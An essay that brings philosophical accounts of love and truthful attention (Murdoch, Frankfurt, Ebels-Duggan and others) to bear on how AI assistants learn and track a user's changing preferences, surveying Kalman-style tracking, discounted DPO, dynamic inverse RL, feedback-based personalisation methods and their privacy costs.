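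In Wong's own theory, whether love is justified depends on how two people understand their relationship over time. They should have similar views of its past, present and future, at least where goals that shape their identities are at stake. Suppose John looks after Mary when she is ill, and she begins to expect that they will marry. She may come to see those months as the start of a marriage, while John remembers them as a pleasant time with no further purpose. If they can't resolve the difference, it may justify ending the relationship.

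A shared past can also help a couple resolve a disagreement about the future. Mary wants three children, but John wants only one because he has seen the chaos in a home with triplets. They may agree on one when they remember how much they have both valued time alone together. Wong concedes that these judgements about past and future affect each other in such complicated ways that it may be almost impossible to say whether a love is justified at a given moment.

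The theory explains how a couple can adjust their plans without starting over, but agreement about the past is not enough to make John irreplaceable. A Replica of John would remember the same illness and have the same plans. Wong says that a duplicate's identity would not have been formed by a relationship with Mary. That seems right, but like Kraut's argument, it depends on what actually happened rather than on the couple's agreement about it.

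Two people can also agree on something false. Louis and Ella might both believe that she gave up the piano because of a plot, and plan their lives around that belief. By Wong's test, their similar view of their past and future would count in favour of their love. Rorty's condition is stricter, because it requires truthful perception as well as mutual change. Truthful attention to other people is also central to Iris Murdoch's moral philosophy. To change with Ella, and not just with his idea of her, Louis needs some way of finding out when that idea is wrong.

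## What does it take to see another person truthfully?

Someone can correct a mistaken idea of another person without meeting that person again. Iris Murdoch, an Irish-British philosopher and novelist, describes such a case in *The Idea of Perfection*, a 1964 essay in The Yale Review. A mother, M, feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D. She finds D good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. She dislikes D's accent and clothes, and thinks her son has married beneath him. But M is very proper, so she behaves beautifully to D and never lets her opinion show.

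M could easily have settled into this grievance, but she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually, D comes to seem refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, spontaneous instead of undignified, and delightfully youthful instead of juvenile. M treats her exactly as well as before.

Murdoch suggests imagining that the young couple have emigrated or that D has died. Then D can't have become more polite and M can't have started treating her better, so the whole change must take place in M's mind. Murdoch needed such a case to argue against Stuart Hampshire and other philosophers of the time, who, as she read them, held that thoughts matter morally only through the choices and public actions they lead to. M's behaviour never changes, so on this view M has achieved nothing, but Murdoch thinks M has plainly done something worthwhile.

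A defender of Hampshire could reply that M's change of mind means only that she would now describe D in different words if she spoke frankly. Murdoch answers that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in the meantime. The defender's account leaves out M's effort, which includes resisting the temptation to enjoy imagining caricatures of D.

### Attention

Murdoch calls what M does "attention", a word she borrowed from the French philosopher Simone Weil and uses for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Attention takes an effort to resist whatever makes a false picture attractive, which for M is jealousy and snobbery. Noticing details is not enough, since M noticed plenty about D's accent while she disliked her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, Murdoch thought egoism and fantasy stop people from recognising that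 others are as real as they are. Her remedy, also drawn from Weil, was "unselfing", or quieting the ego enough to perceive someone else.

Murdoch thinks this continual effort matters more than moments of decision. People can choose only within the world they see, and by the time they face a hard choice, the way they have looked at things for years has usually settled most of it. Someone less polite than M, who had spent those years thinking of D as vulgar, would hardly need to deliberate about whether to invite her to stay.

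A perfect understanding of D is a standard M can aim at but never reach, because she will always miss something and her concepts will change as she looks. Murdoch observes that people understand courage differently at forty than they did at twenty, although the word stays the same. Similarly, M may learn what spontaneity is by thinking about D, and then have reason to think about D again.

More thinking can also make M's view worse. A false picture of someone can be coherent and have its own vocabulary, as M's first picture did with "pert" and "common". Murdoch warns that a smart set of concepts can very efficiently corrupt the people who use it.

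### A juster view or a kinder one

Murdoch admits that some people would say M deludes herself. M's motive may be justice or an attempt to love D, but it may also be love for her son, or reluctance to think that he has made a mistake. Murdoch simply assumes a case in which love or justice is the right explanation. So the example can show that M's effort is a moral activity, but not how anyone would know that her second view of D is better than her first.

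D's behaviour alone can't show whether M's new view of her is accurate, because M could hear the same laugh as noisy or as cheerful. All of M's revisions favour D, which should make M a little suspicious of them. Keller (2022), in *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, points out that how a belief affects another person's well-being is separate from whether the evidence supports it. D might be happier if M thought well of her, but that wouldn't be evidence that D is spontaneous.

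A more useful test is whether M's second look could have lowered her opinion of D. Suppose that D had been belittling her husband, and that M had missed it because she was busy minding D's accent. Attention should then have led M to a harsher view of how D treats him. But if M could not bear to think of her son as unlucky, she would have reached the same favourable view whatever D was like. *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* explains that, in the body of work that includes *The Idea of Perfection*, goodness is the ability to see people undistorted by how one fears, expects or would like them to be. Wanting to like D can therefore distort M's view as much as jealousy did.

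M can also check what her new words for D imply. If D is spontaneous, she should be informal with people she admires, and sorry when her informality hurts someone. If she is informal only with people she looks down on, M's first view of her was closer to the truth. But because D is dead or abroad, M's only evidence is her memories, which she formed while she was jealous.

Other people can supply some of what M lacks. Murdoch says M could get help from someone who knew D and described people in a way M could come to understand. D herself could probably help most, but Murdoch has taken her out of the story. Her absence isolates M's inner effort but also removes the best check on it.

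In *Love and the need for comprehension*, John (2013) defends a "second-person" model of love, on which a lover must respect the beloved's own demands to be known. If D were alive and told M that what looked like simplicity was really shyness, M would have to hear her out, even though D could be wrong about herself too.

### Does friendship require bias?

Some philosophers think a good friend should not be wholly impartial. *Friendship and epistemic norms* (2013) discusses an example from Simon Keller in which Rebecca is about to read her poetry at a café. Her friend Eric often goes there and has found most of the poetry poor. He has never come across Rebecca's poems, and if she were a stranger, he would expect them to be poor too. Keller thinks a good friend would not expect this of Rebecca, even though Eric has no evidence that she writes better than the others. In *Friendship and Belief*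 (2004), Keller concluded that good friendship sometimes requires "epistemic irresponsibility", or carelessness about evidence.

Keller (2009), in a later chapter also called *Friendship and belief*, discusses an incident from the sitcom *Friends*. Joey and Chandler are driving to Las Vegas, where Joey has an acting job that he hopes will be his big break. They are playing a game in which Chandler must answer questions without thinking. Joey asks whether the job will be his break, and Chandler says no. Chandler had to give an unguarded answer, so the complaint against him can't only be that he was tactless. If he has let Joey down, he has done so by believing that the job won't be Joey's break.

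Sarah Stroud made a related argument in *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006). Suppose someone tells you that your friend Sam seduced a person and then cut off all contact. Stroud thinks friendship affects how you investigate the story as well as what you conclude. You would look harder for flaws in it and for innocent explanations than if Sam were a stranger.

*Friendship and epistemic norms* denies any real conflict here, arguing that friendship doesn't require biased beliefs and that any slight bias it permits is within the bounds of responsible thinking. One reason to agree is that friends often have more evidence than strangers. If you have known Sam for ten years, your doubts about the story may come from having seen how he treats people. Eric has no such evidence about Rebecca's poetry, so that case is harder.

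Other replies give a different account of what friendship demands. In *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, Soter (2025) argues for acceptance, which roughly means relying on a claim in what you say and do without necessarily believing it. Eric could behave as though Rebecca's poems will be good while privately expecting them to be of the usual standard. *Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously* suggests that people should take their friends seriously but don't owe them favourable beliefs. Eric would then have to listen to the poems properly, but he could still decide that they were bad.

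A friend's unfavourable opinion can be useful. Cardiff University's *Friendship and understanding* discusses a film in which Beth, a writer, learns that her partner Don dislikes her new book. By the end she agrees that it is not her best work. The essay uses this example to suggest that friendship depends on understanding and can also help people understand themselves.

Patience and a fair hearing explain most of what Keller and Stroud noticed, and neither requires believing against the evidence. M offers D both when she allows for her own prejudice and then looks at D, without deciding beforehand to think well of her. Flattering estimates can let people down. For example, an assistant that overestimated Alice's resolve to eat well would not help her on the evenings when her resolve failed.

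### Whose idea of the good?

Seeing someone accurately does not determine what to do for them. Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, describes love as roughly "a disinterested concern for the flourishing of what is loved". The lover wants what is good for the beloved for its own sake. Frankfurt thinks love is mainly a matter of the will, not of feelings or beliefs. He says he loved his children before he knew much about their characters, and that they are precious to him because he loves them. He even thinks someone can love a thing while recognising that it is utterly bad.

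Murdoch, by contrast, writes that "love is knowledge of the individual". On her account, M's love for D is incomplete as long as M sees D wrongly, whereas Frankfurt's account allows M to love D wholeheartedly and still think her vulgar. But Frankfurt's lover also needs knowledge once she tries to help, because she has to work out what the other person's flourishing consists of. If M had loved D in Frankfurt's sense from the start but still thought her vulgar, she might have tried to help by paying for elocution lessons.

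Kyla Ebels-Duggan rejects that sort of help in *Against Beneficence* (2008). Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, place her among the philosophers who separate love from care. On her view, a lover takes up the ends the beloved has chosen to pursue, instead of promoting what the lover thinks is good for them. Suppose D wants to run a market stall and M thinks D would flourish as a teacher. Frankfurt's account could lead M to steer D towards teaching, whereas on Ebels-Duggan's account D's choice gives M a reason to help with the stall.

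The two accounts suit different relationships. Frankfurt treats parents' love for infants and small children as the purest kind, and sets romantic love aside because it contains too many distractions. A baby has hardly any ends for a parent to share, so the parent has to rely on some idea of what is good for it. Adults do have ends, and overriding them for an adult's own good treats that person as a child. Murdoch drew a similar distinction in an unpublished postscript quoted in *The Political Significance of Murdoch’s Moral Thought*. She wrote that one may think it right to coerce oneself into being good, but not to coerce another. M can be as strict as she likes with her own prejudices, but that does not entitle her to improve D.

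Ebels-Duggan's view is the better guide for an assistant that serves an adult, but it does not settle what the assistant should do when the adult's ends conflict, as Alice's do over the burger. It does rule out the assistant resolving the conflict by forming its own opinion of what is good for Alice and pursuing that.

### Machine love

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) proposes building a kind of love into software, particularly the systems that recommend posts and videos. Lehman uses the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's idea of love as a practical skill of supporting someone's growth, and does not want machines to feel love or imitate the feeling. Fromm divided the skill into care, which is active concern for the person's growth; responsibility, which is being ready and able to respond; respect, which is wanting them to grow in their own way; and a knowledge of them that deepens with time.

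Lehman tried out the idea in a simulation called Maslow's Gridworld. It is named after the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ranked human needs from food and shelter, through safety, belonging and esteem, up to realising one's potential. A simulated person wanders a grid looking for squares that meet their lowest unmet need. They stay on a square until it satisfies that need or a lower one becomes urgent, and every need grows again with time. Each square has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the person, and a replenishment rate, which is how fast it satisfies the need.

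In a supportive grid, the squares that attract simulated people more also satisfy them faster. Lehman then added squares that strongly attracted anyone in need of belonging but satisfied them slowly, as addictive social media might. People spent longer on these squares and met fewer of their needs, and the more slowly the squares satisfied them, the worse they did. In another experiment, an optimisation program redesigned the grid to maximise engagement. Engagement and flourishing rose together at first. Then the program filled the grid with attractive, unsatisfying squares, and flourishing fell, much as true reward can fall when a system over-optimises a proxy. Lehman calls these results intuitive given the assumptions. They illustrate the problem but aren't evidence about how real people respond to social media.

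A real system couldn't measure flourishing directly, so Lehman next used a language model, OpenAI's davinci-003, to judge it. The model is very weak by current standards. It read a summary of what a simulated person had done and judged, as a thoughtful friend might, whether that person was growing. One simulated person repeatedly worked for 75 minutes, browsed social media for 280 and spent 75 on a meal. The model consistently judged that people like this were not flourishing. When Lehman optimised the grid for the model's judgments of flourishing, the simulated people flourished more than in either the supportive grid or the one with addictive squares.

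This judge had M's original fault, because it applied a general picture of heavy social media users to every individual. Lehman added simulated people who spent just as long online but had found communities there that helped them to grow, and the judge wrongly decided that they were not flourishing. The next version knew no more about people in general, but it could ask each person how they felt about what they were doing. After a short conversation, it could consistently tell the two groups apart.

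To test deeper knowledge, Lehman had a language model write diary entries about simulated romances. The system inferred whether each partner's attachment style was secure (comfortable with intimacy), anxious (worried about abandonment) or avoidant (inclined to avoid closeness). It answered only when it was 95% confident and had read at least four entries, and it then made no mistakes about couples with one anxious and one avoidant partner or couples with two secure partners. But when an anxious or avoidant person had a secure partner, it usually classified that person as secure too.

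No real people took part in any of this. Lehman instructed a language model to speak as someone made unhappy by social media, and the system then inferred this from the conversation. Real people may not know that a habit is making them unhappy, or may not want to admit it. Lehman describes studies with people as an important next step.

### From incentives to care

Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, finds that AI training has moved towards care over time. A designer who writes a reward function is like a manager who sets incentives for a subordinate. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the relationship more like that of teacher and apprentice. Christian compares how the system infers a person's goal to how children as young as eighteen months spontaneously help an adult who can't reach something or has no free hand to open a door.

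RLHF lets people teach what they can neither specify nor demonstrate. In a 2017 experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing the better of two video clips a few hundred times in about an hour. But a language model trained on crowd workers' choices gives the answer that a focus group would like most. In Christian's terms, the model has a third-person view of the user, whereas an apprentice has a second-person view. RLHF is the later and more powerful method, but in this respect it is further from attending to an individual.

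Christian thinks that caring for someone takes more than adopting their goals. A system that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from their behaviour would help them gamble. Parents often refuse what a child wants, and Christian considers several possible grounds for refusing. A carer might act on their own wishes, for the sake of the person's future self, in service of the person's higher purposes over lower ones, or on an objective idea of well-being. Christian doesn't choose between these grounds. An objective idea of well-being would fit Frankfurt's account of the lover. Ebels-Duggan requires the purposes to be the person's own, and higher purposes at least meet that requirement.

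Christian also thinks carers should accept people as they are and help them manage without care where possible. The warning example is E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a Machine feeds and houses everyone, but its society destroys babies who seem likely to grow too strong. The narrator explains that they would never have been happy with the life the Machine offers. A system could score very well on satisfied wishes by getting rid of everyone whose wishes it couldn't satisfy. Lehman is similarly concerned about people's independence, and would rather have social media help lonely people find each other than offer them AI companions.

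### What an assistant can borrow from love

Value learning is most like love when the person can correct the picture someone else has formed of them. Rorty asks for love that responds to truthful perception, and M begins to see D better once she accepts that her first impression may be wrong. An assistant does something similar when it treats its model of the user as an estimate, and it has an advantage over M because it can ask Alice. She can cancel an order, or explain that she wanted company more than a burger.

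Corrections help only if the system can represent what they mean. M stops using the concept of vulgarity for D, which is a bigger change than minding it less. A simple value learner that describes meals by their salt, sugar and calories can reweight each of these, but it can never learn that Alice cares who is at the table. Language models are less limited, since they can describe a person in almost any words. They could replace "addicted" with "sociable" as easily as M replaces "noisy" with "gay", and it would be equally hard to tell whether the new word was more just or only kinder.

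The resemblance is weaker on the lover's side. Loving Ella changes what Louis himself values, and he has only one life to spend with her or with someone else. M has to give up a grievance she was enjoying. An assistant can update its estimate of Alice without changing its own aim, and it risks nothing comparable if the estimate is wrong. Its picture of Alice is more likely to be distorted by flaws in its training data or by a reward for keeping her engaged than by anything like M's jealousy over her son. Self-examination of M's kind may not reveal these causes, so people outside the system have to look for them.

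This difference is also a reason not to copy all of Rorty's ideal. When Louis influences what Ella wants, she influences him too, and both have to live with the results. If an assistant changed what Alice wanted, only Alice would have to live with it.

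## How can a learning system follow wishes that move?

An assistant that treats its picture of Alice as an estimate needs a rule for how much each new choice she makes should change that estimate. If it revises too little, it keeps serving wishes she has dropped, but if it revises too much, one odd evening can undo months of learning. Engineers who track ships and aircraft from noisy signals have the same problem, and their simplest method shows the trade-off.

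### A simple tracker

Suppose the assistant is estimating how much Alice likes to spend on dinner. The amount x follows a random walk, so between one dinner and the next it changes by a random step with an average of zero and variance q. Each order y shows the amount only roughly, because noise with variance r affects it too. Perhaps a restaurant was closed, or she had a voucher. In symbols,

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + step (variance q)

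yₜ = xₜ + noise (variance r)

After each order, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (order − old estimate)

The Kalman filter, the standard solution to this problem, chooses the gain K by comparing the noise with P, the variance of the assistant's error just before an order arrives. The order reduces that variance to Pr/(P + r), and Alice's next step adds q. Once the two effects balance, P = Pr/(P + r) + q, which gives

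P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2 and K = P / (P + r)

With q = 0.5 and r = 1, P is 1 and K is 0.5, so each order closes half the gap. If Alice gets a pay rise and the amount jumps by 8 dollars, the expected error falls to 4 dollars after one order, 2 after the next and 1 after the third. An assistant that instead took a plain average of all her orders would need 100 new orders to close half the gap if it had already averaged 100 old ones.

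The plain average does better than the tracker if Alice's wishes never change. An average of 100 orders has an error variance of 0.01. The tracker's error variance stays near 0.33 no matter how many orders it processes, because it always gives half the weight to the latest one. Lowering K to 0.1 would reduce the variance to about 0.05, but halving an error would then take about seven orders. For a given quality of evidence, the assistant can reduce its lag only by accepting more noise. Better evidence helps with both, so asking Alice what she wants to spend may be worthwhile.

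The best gain depends only on the ratio of q to r. If r, the noise in her orders, tripled, the gain would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The assistant knows neither number at the start, so it must estimate them or rely on its designers' guess. The formula also gives the same update after an unusually expensive order whether Alice has had a pay rise or is celebrating a birthday.

### Discounting old comparisons

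With a gain of 0.5, the latest order has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, discount old evidence in the same way when training language models. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO counts a choice from years ago as heavily as one from yesterday. Their version multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

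γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present, t is when the person made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight roughly every 14 time steps, so after 50 steps it counts about 8% as much as a new one. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues divide the resulting error into a learning part, caused by having too little data, and a tracking part, caused by outdated data. Discounting older data more heavily reduces the tracking error but leaves less data to learn from. The only assumption their proof makes about how preferences change is that the total change stays below a known limit. For a simplified class of models, the bound on the loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, compared with the square root for standard methods that assume stable preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes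 sixteen times as much data instead of four times, if the limit on change stays the same.

To test the method, the researchers relabelled existing datasets so that preferences changed over 100 time steps, and trained Llama-2-7b, a small and now old language model, on them. In one test, one reward model chose the preferred answers at first, and a second with different standards chose them later. When the switch came late and reversed more than 70% of the choices, discounting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO at predicting current preferences. The two methods did about equally well when the switch reversed 70% or fewer, or when preferences didn't change. In another test, the preferred answers to survey questions shifted gradually from American ones to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting reached over 60% accuracy and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the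 time step to each prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend, made little difference.

For one group of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the time when preferences changed, which a deployed system would not know. That may matter less than it seems, since any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy in a simpler simulation. A more basic limit is that discounting affects only training before release. The released model keeps the newest preferences from its training data, so it starts going out of date as soon as people use it.

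### Inferring goals from behaviour

Comparisons are convenient because somebody has already said which option is better. When a system has only behaviour to go on, it must work out what the goals are as well as how they change. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, do this by combining several "goal maps", each of which gives a reward to every place an animal can go. The animal's reward for being in place s at time t is

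rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

where uₖ(s) is the reward for that place on map k, and αₖ,ₜ is how much the map matters at that moment. The weights α follow a random walk, as the amount Alice likes to spend did. The algorithm holds the weights fixed while it looks for maps that explain the animal's movements, then holds the maps fixed while it adjusts the weights, and repeats this until both settle.

Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to recordings of twenty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and their maze contained a water port. The method recovered two maps from 200 of their trips, one that rewarded the water port and one that rewarded home. Water mattered more at the start of a trip, and home mattered more after about six seconds. The other ten mice were not thirsty and had no water port. For them, the method recovered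 a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places and made home unattractive. For both groups, the method predicted new trips much better than inverse reinforcement learning with a fixed reward.

The changes the method found happen within a trip and recur from one trip to the next. It can learn them because they recur, as it needs more than a hundred trips. A few months of records might similarly show that Alice wants food early in the evening and company later. But if she becomes a vegetarian, she will probably do so only once, and the assistant can't wait for a hundred examples. The method also analyses finished recordings, where later behaviour helps to explain earlier goals, whereas an assistant has to choose dinner before it can see what Alice does next.

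A random walk makes goals change gradually, which suits thirst and tiredness better than a sudden change of plan. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead proposes goals that switch. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* also includes switches, and adds that what an animal wants and does can depend on what it has done before. An assistant that worked this way could take into account that Alice has just eaten.

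### Learning from ratings

A system that acts while it learns can ask for feedback on each thing it does. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, built one that summarises product reviews for individual shoppers. It divides review sentences into ten themes and keeps a profile of how much each theme matters to the user, with weights that add up to 1. It then picks sentences that fit the profile, and a language model turns them into a summary. After the user rates the summary, the system multiplies each theme's weight by

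exp(η × f × z)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Here f is how far the rating exceeds the user's usual rating, z is the theme's share of the summary, and η is the learning rate. Suppose there are only two themes, price and durability, with weights of 0.5 each. Alice rates a summary 0.3 above her usual level, and 80% of it was about durability. With η = 1, the weight on durability rises to about 0.54. The system also keeps every weight above a small minimum. Without one, a theme whose weight reached zero could never recover, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero.

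Roy and colleagues prove a bound on the system's losses that rises with how far the user's preferences move in total. The bound does not guarantee that the profile is close to what the user wants. The learning rate also falls over time, so the system follows a late change more slowly than an early one of the same size.

In simulations with stable preferences, the updated profile scored 0.398 on a measure of how well the chosen sentences served the user, compared with 0.101 for a profile that never changed. When a simulated user's interest moved from one theme to another, the profile followed after a delay. It recovered poorly when the system always chose the sentences that best fitted the current profile. It recovered better when the system added some randomness, probably because the system kept collecting evidence about other themes. Likewise, an assistant that offers Alice only salad will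 get few signs that she would now prefer soup. To keep up with her, it must sometimes offer something it expects her to like less, which makes some dinners worse.

The simulated ratings came from the same ten themes that the system used to describe its users, which made them unusually easy to learn from. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini simulated the users instead, updating the profile raised the average rating by only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method beat a language model that read recent feedback in its prompt, by 0.701 to 0.474, but that model was the small Gemma-3-4B, and a stronger one might make better use of the same feedback. Human readers chose personalised summaries over generic ones in 69.9% of 259 comparisons. The summaries were written for fixed scenarios, so this result supports personalisation but is not evidence that the system can follow a change in a person's wishes.

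### Updating a language model from conversation

In conversation people rarely give ratings, but they often complain or ask for changes. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn these replies into training data with a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO, but the model answers in a full sentence. The user complains. SDPO shows the model the complaint along with the original question and recalculates how likely each word of the old answer would have been. For each word (strictly each token, which may be part of a word), the training signal is

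A = log(probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 0.6 to 0.2, A is −1.1, and training makes that word less likely in future answers to similar questions. If the complaint raises a word's probability, A is positive, and training makes the word more likely. If the user has only changed the subject, the probabilities hardly move and training barely changes the model.

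Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and a simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. A judge preferred the updated model's answers to the original's over 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and over 95% after 200. In another run, the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, for example from short and casual to detailed and professional, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. When a larger model was given three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, it kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

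These results show impressively fast learning, but the simulated users were consistent and complained whenever they disliked an answer. In the first test, the same language model played the user and judged the answers. Real users may put up with an answer they dislike or say nothing at all. Some may also train the model towards unsafe behaviour, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't by itself tell helpful feedback from harmful.

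Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, used writing by real people and a more selective update. Each user has an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model that stays fixed. When a new batch of the user's writing arrives, the system gives each piece a drift score:

S = −log(p_adapted / p_base) + log(p_base)

Here p_base is the probability the shared model assigns to the piece, and p_adapted is the probability it assigns with the adapter. The first term is high for writing that the adapter has not yet learned to predict, and the second is low for garbled text. The system updates the adapter using only the top 30% of pieces. It also saves up to 50 pieces that remain hard to predict, and uses the relevant ones when it writes.

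Kim and Kim divided the histories of 100 researchers and 100 Amazon reviewers into five periods and asked SPRInG to write each person's later abstracts or reviews. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the generated text shares with what the person actually wrote. SPRInG scored 0.350 on abstracts and 0.326 on reviews, compared with 0.301 and 0.302 for the same model without personalisation. Sudden changes had little effect on its scores. When Kim and Kim replaced two periods of a user's history with somebody else's writing and then switched back, scores stayed within 0.007 of those for the original history.

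The drift score explains less of this success than its name suggests. With the adapter alone, updating on the 30% of abstracts ranked highest by the score gave a result of 0.324, against 0.312 for a random 30% and 0.300 for all of them. Ranking by only the score's second term, which doesn't measure change, gave 0.323. For reviews, choosing at random did almost as well as using the score. Training on less material helped, but these tests don't show that the system was picking out pieces in which a person's preferences had changed.

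### Steering a frozen model

A system can also adapt to a user without changing any weights. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal activations, which affect what it writes next. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, compare the activations for the model's first answer in a conversation with those for an answer it gives after the user has asked for changes. The difference between them, d, is a direction in which the user's feedback pushed the model. Averaging over all S conversations with a user gives a steering vector:

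v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_S) / S

The system adds a small multiple of v to the activations whenever it answers that user. Changes specific to one topic should mostly cancel out in the average, leaving what the user asks for repeatedly, such as shorter answers or more steps in an argument.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, with 60 conversations each. Another language model, playing the user, compared answers on new topics. The best setting raised the average Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, from 1364 to 1605 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 1342 to 1592 for a 32-billion-parameter model. In chess, a lead of that size means winning about four games in five. In a separate test on five users, using a different user's vector lowered the rating by only about 30 to 105 points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from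 changes that most of the simulated users liked.

UPSHIFT follows a recurring wish, but it adapts slowly when the wish changes because it weights all conversations equally. If Alice reversed her preference after 60 conversations, another 60 would only bring the vector back to around zero, and the model's answers would not be personalised to her. Giving more weight to recent conversations, as Son and colleagues do with comparisons, would be an easy fix. A single vector would still work poorly if she wanted short answers about dinner and long ones about her health. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually give to outside developers, and a new version of the model may need new vectors.

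### Weights, profiles and memories

A system can keep what it learns about Alice in a model's weights, in a written profile, or in saved records that it searches when she asks for something. Kim and Kim compared simple versions of all three, using only each period's own data. The table gives the average ROUGE-1 scores.

| Where the system keeps what it learns | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
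| Nowhere (no personalisation) | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Weights | 0.319 | 0.307 |
| Written profile | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Retrieved records | 0.301 | 0.276 |

Personalising through weights scored best, but the lead is not dependable. When the adapters trained on the whole history instead of the latest period, their score on abstracts fell from 0.319 to 0.282 over four periods and ended below that of the model without personalisation. With a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained on one period at a time also did slightly worse than no personalisation. The profiles were a weak comparison, since a small model wrote each one from ten randomly chosen pieces. The scores also measure word overlap with a person's own writing, which is different from doing what the person wants. They are therefore a poor reason to prefer weights for an assistant like Alice's.

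A written profile is the easiest of the three to correct. If it says "avoids fried food", Alice can see that the line is out of date and delete it. Numerical profiles can be readable too. Participants in Roy and colleagues' study matched review sentences to the system's themes with 85% accuracy, when guessing would have given 33%. But an assistant that rebuilds the profile every month from old orders may put Alice's deleted line back unless it also takes her correction into account.

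A system can forget a particular event most easily if it keeps saved records. Once it deletes last Tuesday's order, no later search can find it, although conclusions drawn from it may survive in a profile. Old records can also lead the system to follow wishes the person no longer has. SPRInG keeps the pieces that its adapter predicts worst, whatever their age, and after a real change of taste these may well include examples of what the person used to like. Those examples are useful if the old taste returns but get in the way otherwise.

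Weights are the hardest to inspect and to correct in detail. Alice could easily have the company delete her whole adapter, but she would lose everything it had learned. Removing the influence of one conversation generally means retraining without it, so the company would have to keep her other conversations. If it had trained a shared model on many people's conversations, retraining would take far more computation. SDPO's quick reversal doesn't solve this, because a model that has stopped acting on an old preference may still contain information about it. Steering vectors are easy to delete but just as hard to read.

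A short written profile with dated entries seems the best place for Alice's assistant to keep her lasting preferences, including her standing instruction about fast food. A few saved records could supply the details. Kim and Kim also recommend letting users reset or edit their preferences, which a profile makes much easier.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

An assistant that follows Alice's changing wishes has to keep watching or asking, whereas one with a fixed objective can stop collecting information once it has learned the objective. But it doesn't necessarily have to store everything it sees. The simple tracker needs only its current estimate and the variance of its error, so it can discard each order after using it. PREFER's update can run on the current weights, the latest rating and a running average of earlier ratings. Retrieval needs more storage because it has to keep the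 records themselves.

Even a small estimate can reveal a lot if someone sees it change. A single month's orders show what Alice eats. If she suddenly stops ordering wine and sushi, an observer might guess that she is pregnant, and a sharp fall in her spending might suggest that she has lost her job. Either guess, even if wrong, could harm her if it reached an employer or an insurer.

Learning from conversation also exposes far more of what people write than the system uses. For their main tests on real conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues used a collection that other researchers had made by searching a much larger one for signs of feedback. Those researchers kept only about 3% of the conversations but had to search all of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that learning from such data requires transparency, consent and proper governance. An assistant that reads everything Alice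 writes in case she expresses a preference raises the same issue, and her messages may mention friends who never consented.

Weights can leak private text if a model memorises it. Kim and Kim looked for signs of memorisation in 20 users by comparing the system's scores on abstracts used to train an adapter with its scores on other abstracts. With the adapter alone, both averages were 0.261. With retrieval, the averages were 0.354 for the training abstracts and 0.351 for the others. If the adapters had memorised much of the text, scores on the training abstracts should have been clearly higher. This suggests that the adapters did not copy text wholesale, but an average would hardly change if an adapter had memorised one diagnosis or address. Kim and Kim did not try to extract such details.

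Watching less often is another way to protect privacy, but it makes the assistant's estimate less accurate. In the simple tracker with q = 0.5 and r = 1, an assistant that sees every dinner has an error variance of 1 just before an order and 0.5 just after it. If it sees only every fourth dinner, Alice's taste can move for four steps between observations, and the variances rise to 2.73 and 0.73. The estimate is still quite good just after an observed order but gets much worse before the next one. Alice might accept that to keep three dinners out of four unrecorded, particularly if the assistant can ask her before it orders.

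## Can a system tell a changed wish from a passing one?

Suppose Alice used to choose an evening walk over television 73% of the time, but in the past month she has done so only 50% of the time. In the Boltzmann model of choice, an assistant can infer from these choices only the product of her reliability, b, and the difference in utility between the two options. That product was 1 and is now 0. Perhaps Alice no longer prefers walks, so the utility difference is now 0. Or perhaps she likes them as much as ever but is too tired by evening to choose carefully, so b has fallen to 0. The assistant should stop suggesting walks if her preference has gone, but if she is only tired, she might be grateful for a reminder. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, and another hundred choices of the same kind would not show which is right.

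### Evidence that separates the explanations

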